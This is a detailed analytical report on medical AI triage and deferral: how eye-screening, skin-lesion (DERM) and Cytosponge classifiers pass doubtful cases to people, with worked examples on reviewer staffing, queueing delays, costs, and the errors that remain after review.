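Many eye studies report a lower deferral rate than a clinic would have, because they exclude ungradable pictures. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review of work in poorer countries in which about 31 studies had excluded these pictures from their results. Suppose that 10% of pictures are ungradable and that the software defers 15% of the rest as possibly diseased. The study would report a deferral rate of 15%, but the clinic would have to deal with 23.5% of all pictures.

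The group excluded because their images can't be graded can be large. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) describes an evaluation of a national system in China with about 47,000 patients, of whom 40,665 had gradable images. The review's disease rates leave out the rest, roughly one patient in seven.

Software design can increase the number of eyes reported as ungradable. In a pilot in Oslo, researchers used a version of EyeArt that could not analyse one eye alone, so if one eye was ungradable, the software reported both as ungradable. If 10% of eyes were ungradable and the two eyes were independent, 19% of patients would have both eyes reported as ungradable. The real share would be lower, because people with one cloudy eye often have two. The researchers got around this rule by uploading the pictures of the gradable eye twice (*Comparison of Validity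 and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, 2025).

The accuracy of Google's eye-screening system in Thailand reveals little about the work created by images it rejects. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports that a 2022 study there found 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity. But when Beede and colleagues had earlier observed nurses using the system in Thai clinics, it rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Nurses had to spend time retaking them, and some patients faced a trip to a specialist even though nobody had seen anything wrong with their eyes.

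### Why Singapore's cheapest option kept its graders

Xie and colleagues estimated the cost of three ways of grading eye photographs in Singapore's national programme. In the semi-automated method, software cleared the photographs that looked healthy and people graded the rest. *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* gives the yearly costs per patient, and the 2025 review of health economics gives the accuracy figures.

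| | Cost per patient | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | $77 | 89.9% | 99.2% |
| Fully automated | $66 | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Semi-automated | $62 | 89.9% | 99.6% |

The fully automated version needs no graders but costs more than the semi-automated one because it raises many more false alarms. Out of 1,000 people without referable disease, it would refer 182, while the semi-automated version would refer 4. Having a grader check an image costs much less than an unnecessary specialist appointment. The software's specificity had the largest influence on the cost difference.

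The identical sensitivities are a little suspicious. With the same software and threshold, the two versions can have equal sensitivity only if graders never dismiss a true case, because graders can't recover cases the software has cleared. Real graders would sometimes dismiss one, so the semi-automated version would probably miss slightly more disease than the table shows.

Software might also save time when the picture is taken. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* (2026) reports a median of 5 minutes to take and analyse pictures with the software, compared with 13 minutes for standard photography and human grading. Staff needed one day of training instead of seven. Some of these savings may come from the automated portable camera used with the software.

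### How the NHS sorts skin lesions

Family doctors in England refer hundreds of thousands of people a year to hospital for urgent checks on suspected skin cancer. About 6% of them have it, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. The other 94% also need appointments with the same limited number of dermatologists.

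DERM, a classifier made by the London company Skin Analytics, can remove some patients from the queue for a dermatologist. Staff photograph each lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM labels it as one of three cancers, one of three conditions that are or may become precancerous, or benign. If all of a patient's lesions are labelled benign, the hospital can discharge the patient on that result alone, with advice to return if anything changes. Patients with any other label go to a dermatologist.

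DERM labels a lesion with the most serious diagnosis whose threshold it crosses, which may not be the most likely diagnosis. A lesion with a 95% chance of being a harmless mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma could get the label "melanoma". This rule reduces missed cancers but makes the label a poor diagnosis. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, compared DERM's labels with biopsy results for 318 lesions. DERM's label was exactly right for 28.6% of them, while the dermatologists' diagnosis was right for 61.6%.

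### What a second look found

Before letting DERM discharge patients without human review, some hospitals had a dermatologist check the photographs of every patient it recommended for discharge. These checks show what deferral without them would have missed, although this is not true deferral because a person sees every case. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for two versions of DERM at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk.

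| | DERM would discharge (share of cases it assessed) | Second reader disagreed | Cancers among the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, version A | 1,393 (26.8%) | 502 (36.0%) | 11 |
| West Suffolk, version A | 168 (17.8%) | 81 (48.2%) | 1 |
| Birmingham, version B | 1,486 (41.2%) | 588 (39.6%) | 0 |
| West Suffolk, version B | 297 (25.4%) | 146 (49.2%) | 0 |

The second reading removed much of the saving. The two hospitals saw about 14,500 cases, and DERM assessed about 10,900 of them. On its own, DERM would have discharged 3,344 people, or 23% of all cases. Second readers overruled 1,317 of those decisions, which reduced the share discharged to 14% of all cases.

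With version A, the second look found one cancer for every 130 people DERM would have discharged. With version B, it found none among 1,783, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 600. Thomas and colleagues, some of whom worked for Skin Analytics, concluded that hospitals could safely drop the second look. They also found no patient who had gone home after assessment with either version and later returned to the same service with a cancer. But the data covered only 16 months, and a patient could have gone to a different service.

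Earnshaw and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after following 1,230 lesions at a hospital department in Greater Manchester. The AI, DERM, could not use the pictures of 208 lesions, so a dermatologist reviewed them. DERM would have discharged another 311, but a dermatologist checked these too and sent 80 to a clinic. Four of the 311 were cancers, or about one in 78. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, which is more dangerous.

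Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from version B, even though there were only four cancers. If the risk had been the same in both studies, all four would have fallen in the Manchester group only about once in 2,000 times. The patients, photographs or software version may have differed, and the Manchester dermatologists may have been better at spotting cancers. A good result at one hospital may not be repeated at another.

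A dermatologist's check is fairly cheap compared with a missed cancer. Skin Analytics charges £17 per case for its own dermatologist to do this, on top of £30 for the AI assessment. At that price, checking the 311 Manchester lesions would have cost about £5,300, or £1,300 for each cancer found. The 80 clinic visits would have been an additional cost.

Earnshaw and colleagues credit the AI with saving 274 appointments, or 22% of the total, but a dermatologist had looked at every one of these cases first. Only 231 came from the group that the AI marked for discharge, so most of the other 43 were probably lesions that it could not assess. A dermatologist saved those appointments by looking at photographs, which a hospital can arrange without AI.

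### How many people could DERM discharge?

The estimates vary partly because they use different totals. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* gives an expected discharge rate for DERM of around 30% of cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, points out that Skin Analytics gives both "up to a third" and "up to 40%" in one press release.

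Figures from NICE can reproduce most of this range. About a quarter of lesions are not eligible for DERM, for example because they are under a nail, on the palm of the hand or covered by hair. For the others, NICE gives a sensitivity of 97%, and the company's economic model assumes a specificity of 42%. If cancer is equally common in eligible and ineligible lesions, 10,000 urgent referrals would divide like this:

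| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not eligible for DERM | 150 | 2,350 | 2,500 |
| Deferred to a dermatologist | 436 | 4,089 | 4,525 |
| Discharged | 14 | 2,961 | 2,975 |

The discharged group is 40% of the people DERM assesses but 30% of all referrals. The deferral rate for the whole service is therefore 70%, counting the people DERM can't assess as deferred.

In this example, 99.5% of the discharged people do not have cancer, which matches the figure Skin Analytics gives from its own monitoring. The percentage is high partly because 94% of the people referred did not have cancer. It is consistent with missing 3% of the cancers among the people DERM assesses.

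Dermatologists miss cancers as well. DERM's sensitivity was 94.0% in one study that NICE considered, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists judging photographs. In another, it was 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patients in person. The uncertainty ranges overlapped in both studies, so there is no good evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do.

It is less clear that DERM saves much work where dermatologists already judge photographs and discharge people without an appointment. Estimates of dermatologists' specificity range from 35% to 84.3%, so in the example they would discharge about 2,500 to 5,900 of the 7,050 eligible people without cancer, while DERM would discharge about 3,000. DERM would save dermatologists the time they spend on those photographs, but it could also send many more people to unnecessary appointments. NICE could not tell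 whether DERM was worth its cost in such a service.

### The current NHS position

In May 2025, NICE recommended DERM for three years on condition that the company and hospitals collect more evidence. A health professional must review the cases of patients with black or brown skin, but hospitals can choose whether to include this review for other patients. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

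The exception for darker skin reflects a lack of data. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for 94 lesions in people with the two darkest skin types, and only one was an invasive cancer. DERM referred it correctly, but one case is too few to estimate sensitivity reliably. Black and Asian patients are also more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, which DERM can't assess.

NHS England suggests that hospitals consider starting with a second look for everyone and move to autonomous use once they trust their local process. The large difference between the Manchester results and those for version B supports this approach, provided that a hospital checks enough cases before it stops the second looks. If DERM missed one cancer in every 130 people it cleared, as version A did, a hospital that checked only 100 cleared people would have a nearly even chance of finding no missed cancers.

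All 18 NHS trusts in the South East are to start using DERM from autumn 2026. Stanciuc reports the company's modelled estimate that this will free 13,500 consultant hours a year, or about 27,000 half-hour appointments. A measured saving would have to account for the time dermatologists spend on second looks and on patients who leave the urgent queue but still need treatment.

### Cells collected with a sponge

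Some cell tests also separate a doubtful finding from a poor sample. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and doctors usually diagnose it by passing a camera down the throat. The Cytosponge is a simpler test in which the patient swallows a capsule on a string. The capsule dissolves in the stomach and releases a small sponge, which a nurse pulls back up with cells from the gullet. A pathologist then checks one slide for stomach cells, which show that the sponge went down far enough, and another for cells typical of Barrett's.

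Gehrung and colleagues trained models to make both checks. Their system sorts patients' samples into eight groups by the models' findings and confidence. Software could decide five groups alone, leaving pathologists to review the other three. Using samples from two clinical trials, Gehrung and colleagues estimated that this would reduce pathologists' workload by 57% while matching their accuracy. Like most of the breast and eye studies, this was a replay of past cases.

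Cell tests also need a slide scanner, because a laboratory has to digitise a glass slide before software can analyse it. Eye and skin photographs are digital from the start. Hunter, Hindocha and Lee (2022), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Early Cancer Diagnosis*, cite a survey in which 60% of British institutions had access to a slide scanner in 2018.

### What a deferral costs the patient

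A patient may not notice a deferral or may have to take a day off work for it, depending on why the image was deferred and how the clinic is organised.

| Deferred case | Usual next step | What the patient has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Eye picture with possible disease | a grader looks at the same picture | nothing, unless the grader confirms it |
| Eye picture too poor to grade | a senior grader decides, sometimes followed by a slit-lamp examination | possibly return |
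| Skin lesion in Birmingham or West Suffolk | a hospital dermatologist looks at the photographs | nothing at first |
| Skin lesion in Greater Manchester | an appointment with a dermatologist | attend |
| Cytosponge sample with doubtful Barrett's cells | a pathologist looks at the slides | nothing at first |
| Cytosponge sample without stomach cells | a pathologist checks the slide, and the test may need repeating | possibly swallow another sponge |

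Suppose two eye programmes each screen 1,000 people and defer 200. The first defers 180 people for possible disease and 20 because their pictures are ungradable. The second defers 100 for each reason. If everyone with an ungradable picture has to return, the second programme causes five times as many of these repeat visits, although both programmes defer 20% of people. Better cameras or darker rooms could help the second programme's patients more than a better classifier.

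The skin services all use DERM, but they differ in whether a dermatologist reviews the photographs before an appointment. In Greater Manchester, 711 lesions went straight from DERM to an appointment, and 393 of them did not need a biopsy. Some of those patients received treatment, so their visits were not necessarily wasted. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, a dermatologist looked at the photographs first and could discharge some patients without an appointment.

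A person whose lesion DERM correctly clears of cancer may still have a painful skin disease that a dermatologist would have diagnosed and treated at the urgent appointment. That person may instead have to join the slower queue for routine care. NICE's clinical experts worried that this would delay treatment and move work between queues without reducing it.

Hospitals can also decide how to act on some of DERM's labels. In Greater Manchester, DERM labelled three lesions as actinic keratosis, a rough patch of skin that can become cancerous, but all three turned out to be cancer, and one was an invasive melanoma. The hospital sent everyone with this label to a dermatologist. A hospital that treated the label as low priority could have left the patient with melanoma waiting for months.

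## How many reviewers does a given deferral rate require?

A deferred image gets a prompt answer only if a reviewer has time to look at it. The deferral rate alone can't tell a hospital or a pest-advice service how many reviewers it needs, because the answer also depends on how many images arrive, how long each one takes and how much of the day a reviewer can spend on them. A basic estimate is

staff = images × deferral rate × minutes per deferred image ÷ (productive minutes per person × target utilisation)

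Utilisation is the share of the reviewers' available time that the work fills. A target below 100% leaves them some time to catch up after a busy spell.

Suppose the 10,000 images from the first section's example all arrive in one day, and the classifier defers 2,000 of them. A person would have needed 40 seconds for each of the 8,000 images the classifier handles automatically, or 88.9 hours in total. The deferred images take 65 seconds each, or 36.1 hours in total. The classifier therefore removes 80% of the images but only 71% of the reading time. If a reviewer can read for five hours a day, 36.1 hours is work for about 7.2 people. With a utilisation target of 85%, the formula gives 8.5, so the service needs nine reviewers. With seven, about 60 images would go unread every day and the backlog would never clear.

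### How long does a deferred image take?

The invented times are close to those in PRAIM, where readers spent an average of 39 seconds on exams tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. Not reading the exams tagged as normal would have reduced the number of exams read by 56.7%, but the reading time by only about 43%.

Difficult decisions take longer still. Exams that set off PRAIM's safety-net warning took a median of 99 seconds. In Scotland, de Vries and colleagues timed the extra reviews of exams that only the AI found suspicious. Of the 848 reviews that took up to 30 seconds, 7 led to a recall, compared with 19 of the 114 that took between one and two minutes. If an improved classifier halves the deferral rate by taking over the easier half of the deferred images, the reviewers' hours will probably fall by less than half.

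The estimate also depends on who reads the images. In a reader study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, consultants averaged 81 seconds per mammogram without AI, and senior residents averaged 58. By these figures, a service that used only consultants would need about 40% more people to read the same images than one that used only senior residents. AI assistance shortened readings by 11 seconds for mammograms with cancer and by 18 seconds for those without. Where deferred images contain more disease than average, AI assistance will therefore save less time than a test on ordinary images suggests.

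### Why queues form before reviewers are fully busy

Images don't arrive at an even pace, so a reviewer may have nothing to do for ten minutes and then receive six images at once. The simplest queue model has one reviewer, images that arrive at random, and reading times that vary widely around their average. If u is utilisation, the average wait before the reviewer opens an image is

u / (1 − u)

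service times, where one service time is the average time needed to read an image. The wait is 4 service times at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. For images that take 65 seconds, that means about 4 minutes at 80% and 21 minutes at 95%. The busier reviewer gets through less than a fifth more work, but the images wait almost five times as long.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general version to study people who check the output of AI:

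average wait = u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × service time

Here c² measures how much the review times vary, calculated as their variance divided by the square of their average. It is 0 if every image takes equally long and 1 in the simplest model. A few very long cases can raise it a lot.

As a result, software can reduce the average work per case and still lengthen the queue. Suppose a specialist needs ten minutes per case on average, with a c² of 0.25. AI cuts this to five minutes, but one case in 20 goes wrong and takes the specialist another hour. The overall average is then eight minutes, and c² rises to about 2.7. If the specialist was busy half the time before the change, the average wait rises from 6 to 10 minutes. If the specialist was busy 90% of the time, the average wait falls from 56 to 38 minutes, because the shorter average time per case outweighs the effect of the occasional long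 case.

Images wait much less when several reviewers share one queue than when one reviewer works alone. In the standard model for several reviewers, an image would wait about 16 seconds on average with nine people at 80% utilisation. Waits in real screening programmes are far longer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI in the background at 12 London screening sites. The AI's result was typically ready 18 minutes after the screen, and the first human reading came after about two days. Random gaps between arrivals can't explain a two-day delay, and reading schedules and backlogs are more likely causes.

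### One bad week

Suppose a new camera raises the deferral rate in the example from 20% to 30% for five days. The nine reviewers can together read for 45 hours a day but now receive 54 hours of work. After five days, about 2,500 images are waiting. Once the rate returns to 20%, the reviewers have nearly nine spare hours a day and need just over five days to clear the backlog.

A team of eight could also have handled the normal load, at 90% utilisation. After the same bad week, it would have about 3,900 images waiting and need 18 more working days to catch up. The average deferral rate barely reflects such a week. Over a ten-week season, one week at 30% raises the average only from 20% to 21%, and the formula still gives nine people at that rate.

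A pest outbreak can raise both the number of photographs and the share that the classifier defers. If farmers sent twice as many photographs and the deferral rate rose from 20% to 30%, the reviewers would receive three times as many images. The cotton app's users were willing to wait up to a day for an answer, so a week's backlog would matter to them much more than a queue of a few minutes.

Screening can also produce bursts, for example when a mobile unit uploads all its images at the end of the day. For such cases, Bartolucci and Vivo point to Kingman's approximation, which replaces the 1 in the variability factor with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. If that measure is 4 and c² is 1, the average wait at 80% utilisation is 10 service times instead of 4.

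A technical fault can, without warning, leave reviewers to read images that the AI would normally handle. In the Scottish study, a computer fault stopped the images of 29% of the women from reaching the AI. In the example, a fault on this scale would leave 2,900 images unsorted, and reviewers would have to read them as well as 1,420 images deferred from the rest. The work would rise from 36 to 62 hours and require 15 people at the same utilisation target.

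### How Norwegian radiologists spend their time

The most complete calculation of staff time is the Norwegian one by Hovda and colleagues. It is useful here because it includes the tasks that follow a reading, although in it AI replaces one of the two readers rather than deferring images.

BreastScreen Norway invites about 680,000 women aged 50 to 69 every two years. In 2024, its 16 centres performed 247,122 exams, and 95 people shared the 70.7 full-time radiologist positions. The screening database recorded reading times at 15 centres. They ranged from 0 seconds to 4 hours and 47 minutes, presumably because some radiologists forgot to log out. After Hovda and colleagues excluded the 0.6% of readings over ten minutes, the average was 41 seconds and the median was 25.

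They then rounded the times up, to avoid underestimating work that the database doesn't capture:

- one minute for each reading, with two readings per exam
- five minutes for each consensus discussion, with an average of 2.5 radiologists present (the measured average was 2 minutes 12 seconds)
- one hour of one radiologist's time for each woman recalled, based on the centres' schedules

A working year had 180 days of seven hours, which allows for sick leave, training and breaks.

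On these assumptions, consensus discussions took 2.9 working years and recalls about 6.3, on top of the 6.5 for reading. Together the three tasks filled 22% of the radiologists' time, and reading alone filled 9%. Replacing one reader would save about 3.3 years. Reading filled 21% of the time at a centre with two positions and almost 16,000 exams, but only 5% at one with ten positions, so the small centre would gain far more from the same software.

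Hovda and colleagues also calculated how the workload would change if AI altered the number of discussions and recalls. They kept the time for two readers in these scenarios, but the totals below subtract the 3.3 years that AI would save.

| Scenario | Exams discussed | Women recalled | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, 2024 | 7.2% | 3.2% | 15.8 |
| AI as one reader, nothing else changes | 7.2% | 3.2% | 12.5 |
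| Fewer recalls | 7.2% | 2.0% | 10.1 |
| More discussions, slightly more recalls | 10% | 3.6% | 14.4 |
| Many more recalls | 7.2% | 5.5% | 17.0 |

If the number of discussions stays the same, the saving disappears when the recall rate reaches about 4.8%. Lowering the recall rate from 3.2% to 2.0% would save 2.4 years, nearly as much as removing half of the readings. For a Norwegian centre short of radiologists, the software's effect on recalls therefore matters about as much as the number of readings it replaces.

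The estimate of 3.3 years is probably too high. If each reading took the measured average of 41 seconds, reading would take about 4.5 years and AI would save 2.2. Hovda and colleagues also tried 30 seconds per reading and longer working years, which reduced total reading time to 3.0 or 2.6 years and would halve the saving too. But some of the 70.7 positions were vacant, so reading may take up more than 9% of the existing staff's time. All these figures are projections from measured times, because no Norwegian centre had replaced a reader for the study.

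### From readings saved to hours saved

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from two London centres to measure how much of the reading work saved by an AI second reader is taken up by arbitration. Twenty-two readers settled the cases that needed arbitration, both with and without AI as the second reader. The study counted one arbitration as five ordinary readings.

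| | Centre that arbitrates only disagreements | Centre that arbitrates every proposed recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readings | −50% | −50% |
| Arbitrations | 891 to 2,158 (+142%) | 2,558 to 3,125 (+22%) |
| Reported change in reading time | −36% | −44% |
| Change in reading and arbitration time together | −33% | −34% |

The last row is a recalculation. The reported percentages match the net saving divided by the time for ordinary readings alone, which leaves out the time people already spent on arbitration. With that time included, the percentages for the two centres are almost equal.

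Even these savings assume that an arbitration counts as five readings. Based on times measured in Norway, a consensus discussion takes about as much staff time as eight readings, which would make the London savings 24% and 27%. The AI also couldn't process 8.7% of the exams, for example because a woman had breast implants, and those exams still need two readers.

Kelly and colleagues simulated the same AI as a second reader at five English screening services. Ordinary readings fell by 46.4%, arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, and total reading time fell by 32.1%. These figures include the exams that the AI couldn't process. The results are similar to those of Warren and colleagues, but both papers come from the same research programme and use overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

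Deferral avoids most of this extra arbitration but has its own drawbacks, as this extended version of the 10,000-image example shows. The quantities are invented, except for the time for a joint decision, which is a Norwegian figure.

| Task | Amount per day | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading deferred images | 2,000 at 65 seconds | 36.1 |
| Joint decisions on difficult cases | 100 at 5.5 minutes of staff time | 9.2 |
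| Audit of automatic cases | 400 at 40 seconds | 4.4 |
| Reading repeat images | 100 at 65 seconds | 1.8 |
| Checking thresholds and failed transfers | | 3.0 |
| Total | | 54.5 |

At 85% utilisation, the service now needs 13 people instead of nine, plus someone to take the repeat images. Hovda and colleagues also count the costs of licences, hardware, integration with existing computer systems and local testing. Medical physicists and IT staff do part of this work, and they are often scarce too.

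These figures exclude the time spent on patients whom reviewers call back. At one hour each, recalling 1% of the 10,000 would take 100 hours, more than the 88.9 hours of reading that the classifier saved. Singapore's cost comparison for eye screening was consistent with this.

### Should the threshold or the workload stay fixed?

A system with a fixed threshold defers every image whose score is in the doubtful range, so the workload depends on the images. If the review budget is fixed instead, the system defers the same number of images every day, starting with the least certain, and the threshold varies.

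Suppose the number of doubtful images in the example doubles to 4,000 for one day. As before, the classifier is wrong on 1% of the clear images and 20% of the doubtful ones, and reviewers are wrong on 5% of the doubtful ones.

| | Ordinary day | Surge, fixed threshold | Surge, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images deferred | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Reviewer hours needed | 36.1 | 72.2 | 36.1 |
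| Errors once all images have an answer | 180 | 260 | 560 |
| Images unread by nine reviewers at the end of the day | 0 | about 1,500 | 0 |

The fixed budget prevents a backlog but adds 300 errors. The true number might be somewhat lower, because the reviewers would receive the least certain of the 4,000 images and the classifier would handle the easier ones. On a quiet day, a fixed budget fills the reviewers' time with images that the classifier would almost always have got right.

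The fixed threshold looks safer in this table, but only if the reviewers stay as accurate and the patients or farmers can wait. In Bartolucci and Vivo's mathematical model, a reviewer who wants to minimise total costs should check fewer of the AI's results and spend less time on each when other work is waiting. They didn't observe any reviewers. Tiredness could also reduce accuracy.

A compromise is to adjust the threshold as the queue changes. Lykouris and Weng studied this for social media posts in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024). Platforms typically use fixed thresholds, which cause delays when many posts are borderline and leave moderators with time to catch other mistakes when few are. Their rule sends a post to a moderator only if the expected harm of leaving it to the software outweighs the harm of delay, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already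 waiting. In simulations, it did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule for a similar problem, in which a language model answers questions and can pass them to experts. The system should defer when

P(model right) < 1 − M/E

where E is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the cost of adding one more case to the queue, including the delay it causes for later cases. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10. If M is 1 when the queue is short, the system defers every answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. If a long queue raises M to 3, it defers only those below 70%. When experts could finish each question before the next one arrived, taking the queue into account brought no benefit.

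The derivation assumes that experts never make mistakes, and the tests used mathematics and medical exam questions, not images. In cancer screening, such a rule might also be unfair, because two women with identical mammograms could be handled differently depending on how busy the clinic was. A service could reduce this problem by having a person read every exam above a set level of risk and adjusting the threshold only for exams below it.

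Kelly and colleagues had to make a similar adjustment in their London test. They had set the AI's threshold using mainly mammograms from 2016. On new exams in late 2023, the AI recommended recalls for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recommended 3.8% and 5.3%. A newer type of mammography machine was one likely cause. After about two weeks, the researchers chose a stricter threshold to keep the AI's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's and the expected number of arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual level.

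The first service met the recall target, with recall rates of 6.7% for the AI and 4.7% for the first reader. The second service, where the rates were 10% and 4.7%, did not. The rates also varied so much from week to week that lasting changes were hard to distinguish from chance. The AI's output affected no patients in this test, but in live use, two weeks at the first threshold could have more than doubled the number of exams sent to arbitration.

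### What changed after deployment?

Before-and-after measurements are rarer than projections, and most concern systems in which people still read every image. After the Capital Region of Denmark introduced AI into breast screening in November 2021, one radiologist read the exams that the AI classified as likely normal, and two read the rest. De Vries and colleagues cite a measured 33.5% fall in reading workload.

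The median time between screens nevertheless grew, AuntMinnie reports, from 845 days among the 60,751 women screened before the change to 993 days among the 58,246 screened after it. The pandemic may well have caused much of the delay, so the figures don't show that AI lengthened the interval. But they do show that a service can save a third of its readings while women wait almost five months longer for their next screen. The 33.5% is also a reduction in readings, not in hours or staff, as is the 44% from MASAI. Andreas Lauritzen, one of the researchers, says of radiologists in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* that AI "reallocates their time to more pressing tasks", such as diagnosing the women who need further tests.

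Nicholls reports that Karin Dembrower, head physician of a Swedish department, told a conference that AI had eased the load on radiologists who had been working evenings and weekends to reduce the queues. The account includes no figures for the effect on working hours.

The best measurements of waiting time come from studies of software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,252 chest scans of patients with a suspected blood clot in the lungs at an American teaching hospital. After the hospital introduced the software, the average time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours. On nights and weekends, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

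Queueing theory predicts this pattern, because moving a scan forward helps only if other scans are ahead of it. A new exam arrived every 2.2 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.2 minutes outside them. Thompson and colleagues' queue model predicted savings of 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes outside them, and the hospital's actual savings were 22.2 and 2.8 minutes. An earlier theoretical paper, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), concluded that such software helps most in busy departments with few staff.

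The software may not account for all of the measured improvement. Judging by the lengths of the two periods, the hospital introduced it around the end of 2019, so most of the later scans date from the pandemic, when the workload may have been unusual. Thompson and colleagues also excluded 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because the recorded times showed the report finished before the scan. Other hospitals' results for the same condition are mixed. One saved a statistically significant 12 minutes, while two others saved 7 and 8 minutes, neither of which was significant.

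With this kind of software, a radiologist still has to read every scan, and the scans that move back in the queue wait a little longer. A hospital that wants the same number of radiologists to handle more scans would have to reduce how much reading the scans require.

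## How much error does human review remove, and what remains?

In the first section's example, human review reduced the errors on 10,000 images from 480 to 180. Reviewers made 100 of the remaining errors, on the 2,000 images the classifier deferred. The classifier made the other 80 on the 8,000 images that nobody reviewed.

The figure of 100 assumes that reviewers are wrong on 5% of deferred images. The total changes a lot if they do better or worse:

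| Reviewer error on deferred images | Reviewers' errors | Errors in automatic cases | Total | Errors removed by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 80 | 80 | 400 |
| 5% | 100 | 80 | 180 | 300 |
| 12% | 240 | 80 | 320 | 160 |
| 20% | 400 | 80 | 480 | 0 |

When reviewers misjudge 12% of deferred images, review removes little more than half as many errors as when they misjudge 5%. A service that tested its reviewers on ordinary images could easily underestimate their error rate by this much, because images that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too.

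### Hard for both

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated a system that clears low-risk mammograms and defers the rest to a radiologist. They used 114,229 exams from the University of California, San Francisco, and knew both what the radiologists had originally decided and which women had a cancer diagnosis within a year. At one threshold, the AI would have cleared 75% of the exams. Their counts give these error rates for the radiologists:

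| | Exams the AI would clear | Exams it would defer | All exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the radiologists missed | 82 of 223 (36.8%) | 66 of 641 (10.3%) | 148 of 864 (17.1%) |
| Women without cancer recalled | 5,803 of 84,997 (6.8%) | 3,373 of 28,368 (11.9%) | 9,176 of 113,365 (8.1%) |
| All errors | 6.9% | 11.9% | 8.2% |

Radiologists were wrong on 11.9% of the deferred exams, compared with their average error rate of 8.2%. Nearly all of the errors on deferred exams were false alarms. Radiologists missed a smaller share of the cancers in these exams than overall, because the AI deferred everything suspicious, including obvious tumours. A rule that defers only uncertain exams, like the one Verboom and colleagues tested, leaves out many obvious tumours, and radiologists made more mistakes on the exams it deferred.

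The overlap is clearest among the cancers that the AI would have cleared. If the AI and the radiologists had missed cancers independently, they would have had about 38 misses in common, but the actual number was 82. Some of these tumours may not have been visible on the mammogram, because a cancer counted as missed if it was found within a year of a mammogram that had not led to a recall.

### When cancers are rare

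Deferral also changes the mix of images a reviewer sees. In the San Francisco simulation, 0.76% of all exams had cancer, compared with 2.2% of deferred exams. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues pointed out that this could help. *The message matters*, a paper on computer aids for cancer detection, lists ten laboratory studies in which people missed a smaller share of targets when targets were more common.

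Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at an American hospital missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one session. The radiologists missed 30% of the test cancers in the clinic, where about 1% of exams had cancer, and 12% in the session, where half did. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, although that difference could be due to chance.

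The radiologists could see most of the cancers they had missed. Of the 15 missed in the clinic, all six readers found the same seven in the session, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Evans and colleagues think that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something. But the session also differed from the clinic in other ways. For example, the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers.

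Deferral is unlikely to produce a gain this large in breast screening. Adding the test cases raised the share of clinic exams with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, which Evans and colleagues considered too small a change to affect how radiologists read. Deferring exams at the San Francisco threshold would also raise the share about threefold. A set of pest photographs from an outbreak, half of which might show the pest, would be closer to the conditions of the session.

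*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) showed that common deferral methods pass a disproportionate share of images from the rarer class to human reviewers. In one set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods were set to defer 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people, recruited online, to sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Some people received an even mix, while others received a mix in which 90% of the pictures belonged to one class. People did worse on whichever class was in the majority. They recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies in the even mix, but only 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth. Overall, they sorted 75% of the pictures correctly with the even mix and about 65% with the uneven ones.

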